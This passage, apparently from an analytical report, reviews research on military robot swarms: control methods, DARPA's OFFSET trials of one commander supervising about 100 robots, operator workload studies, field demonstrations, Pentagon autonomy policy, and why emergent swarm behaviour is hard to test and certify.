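| Centralized control | A central planner gives each robot its task | Finds good solutions quickly, but needs a lot of bandwidth |
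| Hierarchical control | "Squad" leaders direct small groups and take orders from above | Moves some decisions closer to the action, but still depends on links up and down |
| Coordination by consensus | Robots vote or bid for tasks | Needs less bandwidth, but the robots must be able to communicate |
| Emergent coordination | Robots react to one another or to changes in their surroundings | Can survive jamming, but is harder to predict and may take longer to find the best solution |

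These models concern how the machines coordinate with each other, while Ilachinski's four methods concern the orders people give them. An operator could call a play and leave either a central planner or a flock to carry it out. But a group that depends entirely on the central planner is not a robot swarm in Ilachinski's sense.

Military officers disagree about how much predictability to give up. In *UAV Swarming?*, a US Air Force Research Laboratory paper, Clough (2002) warned that emergent control gives only probabilistic results. An engineer might estimate that a swarm has a 90 percent chance of finishing a search within an hour, but could not say when it would finish. In *Designing for Doctrine*, Enloe thinks commanders should accept less precision. He contrasts drone light shows, in which a central system controls every drone's position, with swarms whose members can navigate and avoid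 collisions on their own after receiving a general order. These swarms can keep working when communications fail.

Enloe, an Air Force captain, is most persuasive about missions such as keeping aircraft out of an area, where it matters little which drone goes where. Precision matters much more if a swarm must attack one building and spare the one next door. As a compromise, Scharre suggests that a swarm coordinate centrally while it has the bandwidth and switch to local decisions when it does not. He also wants operators to learn when to correct a swarm and when correcting it would make things worse.

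### One commander and 100 robots

The largest test of these ideas with published workload data comes from OFFSET, a program of DARPA, the US defense research agency. Its teams operated drones and ground robots in mock towns on military bases. Based on the final exercise in November 2021, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can.

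The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. Orders, such as to survey a building, went to a program called the dispatcher, which could choose suitable vehicles nearby. The commander could also launch parts of a prewritten mission plan. This is essentially playbook control, and Adams, quoted by Oregon State University, compared it to a quarterback selecting a play and making small adjustments.

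An algorithm estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, partly from heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. It classified 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says that overload was frequent but lasted "just for a few minutes at a time". A few minutes could matter a great deal in combat, especially if the swarm was under attack.

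The 3.2 percent figure is approximate. The researchers could not fit an eye tracker under the headset, so they estimated visual workload from a model of a different job, supervising a single large aircraft. The noise meter kept failing, and they replaced its bad readings with random values based on the good ones. They were also evaluating their own team's system, with only two commanders, both of whom had worked on the project since 2017. The exercise shows that experts can do the job, but not how much training an ordinary soldier would need.

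Some parts of the task were easier than they would be in war. Printed tags that the robots' cameras could easily read represented enemies, civilians and explosives. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a less reliable recognition system could increase the commander's workload. The commander also had a lot of help, including from people who changed batteries and watched for safety problems. Another OFFSET team, in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), describes five human roles, with one person following the overall situation and another giving the swarm its orders. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) shows that even the launch area can limit a swarm's size.

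The commanders' comments are more revealing than the workload average because they match Lewis's three classes and show that the effort of commanding the same swarm depended on its task. A single order to survey a building took little effort when the dispatcher chose the vehicles. When it could not, the commanders had to pick vehicles one at a time, which one of them called "not only tedious, but error prone", and they had no attention left for the wider mission. Some targets required several robots to be within range at once, so the commander had to position them together without losing any to the target.

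The exercise also exposed weaknesses in the playbook and proxy methods. Starting a prepared plan took little work, but one commander said there was no real way to amend it when new information arrived, so the commanders issued separate orders to deal with surprises. At one point, the position data ran at least half a minute late, and the same commander said, "We were flying blind." A drone flying at 5 meters per second covers 150 meters in half a minute.

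In the largest deployment, with 140 physical and 50 simulated vehicles, the two commanders divided the area between them. One found this easier, but the other found it harder, partly because it was difficult to tell whether something near the boundary had resulted from their own orders or their colleague's. Sharing control reduces the number of robots each person must supervise, but it can make the swarm's behavior harder to explain.

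OFFSET overturns part of Ilachinski's 2016 finding. One trained person can direct about 100 robots on some missions, so control can scale. The evidence that control can also be flexible is weaker because the mission plans were rigid. Two expert commanders are also too few to validate a method for general use.

The program is an even less complete test of Ilachinski's claim that swarms surprise people. The dispatcher, a central program, assigned vehicles and kept some of their tasks from conflicting, so much of the coordination did not emerge from local rules. Adams and colleagues measured how hard the commanders worked, but not how well they could predict the robots' behavior. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a different OFFSET test that relied less on directing individual robots. The operator marked important areas on a tablet, and the robots adjusted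 their paths to spend more time there. The method still worked after hardware faults reduced the group from four rovers to two, but four rovers are not a swarm by Ilachinski's standard.

*GURU* (2026), a proposal for a system to automate engineering and operations, concludes from OFFSET's repeated overloads that people should set goals and limits, deal with exceptions and authorize important actions, while the aircraft handle their own movement and coordination. This would spare the operator many small decisions but leave them with the unusual cases, which are the hardest to understand after a long period of watching a swarm work normally.

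### Keeping track of a changing swarm

Combat losses and reinforcements will change the number of robots an operator has to watch. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affected 34 people recruited online. The participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colors flocking under the Boids rules. Partway through each clip, one drone vanished. Participants then named its color and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

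In the first study, 16 people watched clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones. From one clip to the next, the number of drones rose by two, fell by two, or stayed the same. These small changes had little effect on accuracy. But compared with when the number stayed the same, people tended to report an equal or higher workload after a decrease and an equal or lower workload after an increase. A commander who loses drones a few at a time may therefore find that the workload falls less than expected.

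The second study gave 18 people swarms of 8 to 24 drones and changed the number by larger amounts. When the number changed by eight, accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases, while the earlier pattern in workload disappeared. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a big change causes a mental reset, and they advise designers to consider using such changes deliberately. They had predicted that bigger changes would move workload further from its usual level, but the differences shrank. A reset could explain this, but the evidence is thin because the experiment did not test for one separately.

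Hunt and colleagues also note that the number of robots one person can supervise depends on the task, the interface and the swarm's behavior. Their participants gave no orders, and software could often detect a missing drone. Real operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with unfamiliar problems.

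## Field demonstrations and the testing of military swarms

Between 2014 and 2016, the US Navy and a Chinese state company showed that groups of unmanned boats or aircraft could move together outdoors. Ilachinski took these demonstrations as signs that the hardware was becoming available faster than anyone could work out how to use it. They provide little evidence about how often swarms behave unexpectedly, because the sponsors chose the tasks and mostly publicized successes. A weapon has to meet a much higher standard than a demonstration does, and Ilachinski argues that the Pentagon's existing tests could not show that a swarm meets it.

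### Early demonstrations

In 2014, the Office of Naval Research sponsored a demonstration in which 13 unmanned boats escorted a crewed control ship on the James River in Virginia. The boats used a control system called CARACaS (Control Architecture for Robotic Agent Command Sensing). When a simulated enemy vessel appeared, they left the ship and surrounded the vessel. Ilachinski gives the number of boats but not how many operated autonomously. The Navy said at the time that some did and others were remotely controlled, so fewer than 13 were coordinating on their own. It also said that a sailor would have to authorize any shot.

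A smaller Navy trial in 2016 is better evidence of self-coordination. Four boats patrolled part of the lower Chesapeake Bay, and when an unknown vessel entered the area, the boats themselves selected one to approach it while the others kept patrolling. Four boats are too few to be a robot swarm in Ilachinski's sense.

The Office of Naval Research also sponsored LOCUST (Low-Cost UAV Swarming Technology), which launches small drones in quick succession from tubes. In 2015 the office announced that nine drones had synchronized and flown in formation without a pilot steering each one. Formation flying alone doesn't show that drones can divide a mission among themselves or cope with losses.

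According to Ilachinski, a demonstration at China's 2016 Zhuhai airshow showed several dozen drones flying in swarm patterns, coordinated through a communication network. The developer, China Electronics Technology Group, put the number at 67. But such a network could equally well carry orders from one leader or negotiations between neighboring drones.

A scripted light show and a self-organizing flock can both form a ring, so they are hard to tell apart by watching. Removing a drone makes the difference easier to see. A scripted ring will keep the gap unless someone has written a script for that loss, whereas drones that respond to their neighbors can spread out and close it.

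In January 2017, the month Ilachinski's report is dated, the Pentagon described a test in which three fighter jets had released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake, California, the previous October. It said the drones made decisions collectively, had no leader and adapted when drones joined or left the group. This description fits Ilachinski's definition of a robot swarm better than the James River exercise does. But it came from the program's sponsor, and a short public summary cannot show how often the drones failed or behaved oddly.

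### What swarms would be for

Surveillance was one of three main kinds of mission that Ilachinski expected swarms to make possible. Drones would watch a wide area for a long time and rearrange themselves after losses. If 20 drones share 100 square kilometers equally, each covers 5. If four are shot down, the remaining 16 can each cover 6.25, although they will probably revisit each spot less often.

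A swarm could also act as a jammer spread across many aircraft. An enemy who destroys a lone jamming plane can use its radar again, but a swarm that loses drones could move others into their place or change which ones transmit. Ilachinski imagined an attacking swarm as one guided weapon whose parts arrive together. Suppose a ship can shoot down eight drones in the time they take to cross its defended zone. If 30 arrive at once, 22 get through, but the ship may stop them all if they arrive in well-spaced groups of six.

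Unexpected swarm behavior matters more in some of these missions than in others. If a surveillance swarm bunches up, part of the area goes unwatched for a while. If a jamming swarm does the same, it may expose friendly aircraft to a radar their pilots believe is jammed, and an attacking swarm could hit the wrong target. A good safety record in surveillance is therefore weak evidence that the same software is safe to use in an attack.

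Ilachinski complained that operational analysis, the study of how forces would use a technology and whether it would help them, was lagging behind swarm hardware. Analysts have to work out, for example, whether many cheap drones are better than a few capable ones for a particular mission. His October 2017 companion report lists the disconnect between designing autonomous systems and deciding how to use them as one of the four main gaps. He thought the military tended to replace a human with a machine without changing the rest of the operation, which carried over limits that applied only to people. He recommended wargames to explore new tactics, and new measures of how well autonomous systems perform.

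A robot can do what its engineers promised and still be of little use to the people it was meant to help. Ilachinski's history of military robots includes an example, the LS3, although it wasn't a swarm. This four-legged robot could carry up to 400 pounds and follow a leader by sight. The program ended in 2015, partly because the robot was too loud and was hard to fit into a Marine patrol.

Judging by the budget figures Ilachinski cites, little of the effort went into such questions. The Pentagon's proposed 2017 budget had about $4.46 billion for drones, and the Army's share included $4.7 million to study swarming. The comparison is rough because other services had swarm projects too. Benson (2018) wrote in *Swarming Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems* that the US military had yet to develop the theory, operational concepts and tactics it needed to use swarms. Benson, an Army major, wanted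 the Pentagon to give swarming drones a higher priority, so the criticism came from supporters of the technology as well as people wary of it.

### What the Pentagon requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's November 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, required rigorous testing of hardware and software, including analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior" caused by complex operating conditions. Weapons also had to work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, and be robust enough to minimize failures that could lead to unintended attacks.

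Testers can search for behavior that nobody has anticipated, for instance by running a swarm from thousands of random starting positions and examining the strangest results. They won't find everything, but the directive didn't require them to. It called for minimizing dangerous failures, with testing matched to the possible consequences. Ilachinski is right that this is difficult, but it is easier than predicting everything a swarm might do.

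Ilachinski was also wrong to write, in a footnote, that the directive "expressly prohibits" the use of lethal fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The 2012 text did not ban them. It required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it exempted several categories from special review, including weapons that attack only targets a person has selected and some supervised defenses against incoming attacks.

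Other autonomous weapons needed approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense could waive that review in cases of urgent military need. The policy could therefore permit a lethal swarm that chose its own targets, though the approval process was demanding. This makes Ilachinski's criticism of testing more important, because officials need evidence to decide whether to approve such a weapon.

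The January 2023 revision kept the senior review and still contained no general ban. It added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and set up a working group to advise on reviews. It also exempted certain operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles against other machines, which could cover an unmanned boat that shoots down drones attacking it.

### Why swarms are hard to test

Ilachinski gives four reasons why existing tests could not supply the required evidence. The first is that a system can be in too many states to test them all. If each of 20 drones can be in one of ten modes, such as searching, returning or avoiding a collision, the swarm has 10²⁰ possible combinations of modes. A computer checking a million combinations per second would need about three million years to check them all.

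That figure exaggerates the difficulty if the drones are interchangeable. If only the number of drones in each mode matters, 10,015,005 combinations remain, and the same computer could check them in about ten seconds. But position, speed and battery charge usually matter too, and including them makes an exhaustive check impossible again. Engineers can reduce the problem by making the robots identical and their rules simple, but they will rarely eliminate it.

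A swarm's behavior depends on wind, terrain, jamming and what the enemy does, so testers cannot examine the machines in isolation. These factors multiply the number of cases to test. If each of the four had ten possibilities, there would be 10,000 environments, even before considering that conditions change during a mission.

The third reason is unpredictability. Ilachinski says existing tests aren't detailed enough to deal with emergent behavior. This reason overlaps with the first two, because a tester who could try every state in every environment would already have seen the behavior. It matters most as a separate reason when the swarm or its enemy learns, because the cases to test then change during the test.

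Ilachinski writes that an operator's trust in a swarm is not a built-in property of the machine, so scripted tests in closed environments cannot establish it. An operator may ignore a real fault if they trust the swarm too much, or interrupt it just before it recovers if they trust it too little. Testers can study this by having operators supervise swarms that sometimes fail and recording when the operators step in. The results will depend on who the operators are and how they have trained.

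For these reasons, testers can't try every case, but they can test a sample, as testers of aircraft and missiles do. If a swarm completes n independent missions without a dangerous failure, and the missions represent the conditions it will face, testers can calculate an upper limit on how often it is likely to fail. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95 percent confidence, they need the smallest n for which (1 − p)ⁿ is no more than 0.05.

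| Failure rate to rule out | Missions needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

A single successful demonstration is weak evidence that a swarm is reliable. A swarm that fails 95 percent of the time still has a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in any one demonstration. Flying more drones adds little evidence. A mission with 100 drones counts as one trial of the group's behavior, because one bad interaction could affect all of them.

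Running nearly 3,000 live missions would be very expensive, so most would have to be simulated. Ilachinski recommends borrowing methods from researchers who build agent-based models, even though he considers the validation of those models poor. The recommendation still makes sense if engineers use the simulator mainly to find failures. When a simulated swarm splits in two, they can recreate the conditions with real drones and see whether the same thing happens. They should be much less reassured if the simulated swarm never splits, because the model may have left out whatever would cause it.

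Sampling also requires test missions that resemble those the swarm will face in war. Better simulators will not guarantee this, because an enemy will look for conditions the testers neglected. If jamming occurs in 1 percent of test missions but the enemy jams every flight, the average failure rate in testing will be misleading. Testers can reduce this risk by hiring people to attack the swarm and reporting the results for each condition separately. Ilachinski's four reasons support such tests better than they support the conclusion that useful assurance is impossible.

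### Recertifying systems that learn

Testing gets harder if a system keeps learning after it enters service. Ilachinski argues that testers need to retest such a system periodically rather than certify it only once. The intervals between tests would depend on the system's history and what it has encountered on missions.

Two identical swarms could pass the same test and then learn to behave differently. One might spend six months searching open desert and learn to spread out widely, while the other works in a city and learns to stay close together so that buildings don't block its radios. If commanders then send the desert swarm into the city, it may lose contact with half its drones. The original certificate no longer accurately describes either swarm, and annual retesting might come too late.

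The 2012 directive required new testing after changes to a system, to make sure the changes had not damaged its safety features, and extra tests for any new operating state. It is less clear how to apply that rule when the changes are small and continuous. Testers could limit how far a swarm's behavior may drift before the swarm must be retested.

Designers can also avoid the problem by turning learning off before deployment. Every swarm then runs the version that testers examined, and engineers use data from missions to train the next version. The swarm loses some ability to adapt during a battle, and emergent surprises are still possible, but the test results stay relevant until the next update.

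Ilachinski reports that Pentagon programs took an average of 91 months to get from the first comparison of options to initial use. Drone software can change many times in that period, and any update that affects how drones interact could make the results of earlier swarm tests unreliable. Testers would need automated trials they could repeat for every version, with live flights for the riskiest changes.

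### Programs and combat since 2017

Later American programs went beyond formation flying. In the Air Force's Golden Horde project, small bombs exchanged information after release and chose among targets within limits planners had loaded beforehand. The Pentagon's Replicator program, announced in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Press reports after the deadline put deliveries in the hundreds. A swarm also requires coordination among the drones, and in November 2024 the Pentagon awarded separate contracts for software to provide it. In January 2026 it announced a $100 million prize competition for software that would let commanders direct groups of unmanned vehicles in plain language.

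The Chinese company behind the Zhuhai demonstration flew 119 fixed-wing drones in 2017, according to the state news agency Xinhua. In January 2026, state television reported that one soldier could supervise more than 200 drones. These reports are good evidence that Chinese developers can fly large groups of drones, but they give less information about how much the drones coordinate on their own, how well they work under realistic jamming, or how many trials failed.

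Combat reports often call any large drone attack a "swarm." Benson cites the January 2018 attack on a Russian airbase in Syria as a sign of what swarms might do. Russia's defense ministry counted 13 drones across two bases and said they were flying to preset coordinates. In June 2025 Ukraine used 117 drones against Russian airfields, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said each had its own pilot. Russia has sent more than 800 drones at Ukraine in a single night, mostly on routes planned before launch. Many drones arriving together can overwhelm a defense without coordinating in flight, so these attacks support Ilachinski's ideas about massed attack but provide little evidence about emergent behavior.

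A few reports describe drones that did coordinate in combat. *New Scientist* reported that Israel used a drone swarm in Gaza in May 2021 to find and attack militants, although public accounts gave little detail about how the drones worked together. The *Wall Street Journal* described a clearer case in September 2025. Ukrainian soldiers using software from the company Swarmer set a target area, and the drones decided among themselves when each would strike. Units had used the software more than 100 times, usually with three drones and sometimes with as many as eight, which is still below Ilachinski's threshold of about ten. The company had also tested 25 drones together.

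The best-documented surprises in US trials had more ordinary causes than emergence. In the first Golden Horde flight test, in December 2020, two bombs communicated and jointly selected targets. But someone had loaded the wrong software, so the new target locations never reached the bombs' navigation systems. Both bombs instead hit a preset backup location, as the engineers had intended for such a failure.

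Reuters reported in August 2025 that two unmanned boats from different companies had collided during a US Navy test off California. One had stalled, and the other struck it and rode up over its deck. Reuters attributed the accident to software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The accident fits Ilachinski's warning about autonomous systems operating alongside one another, because it involved machines from different makers and the people running them, though two boats are not a swarm and no complex pattern emerged from their local rules. Testing each company's boat separately might well have missed the problem.
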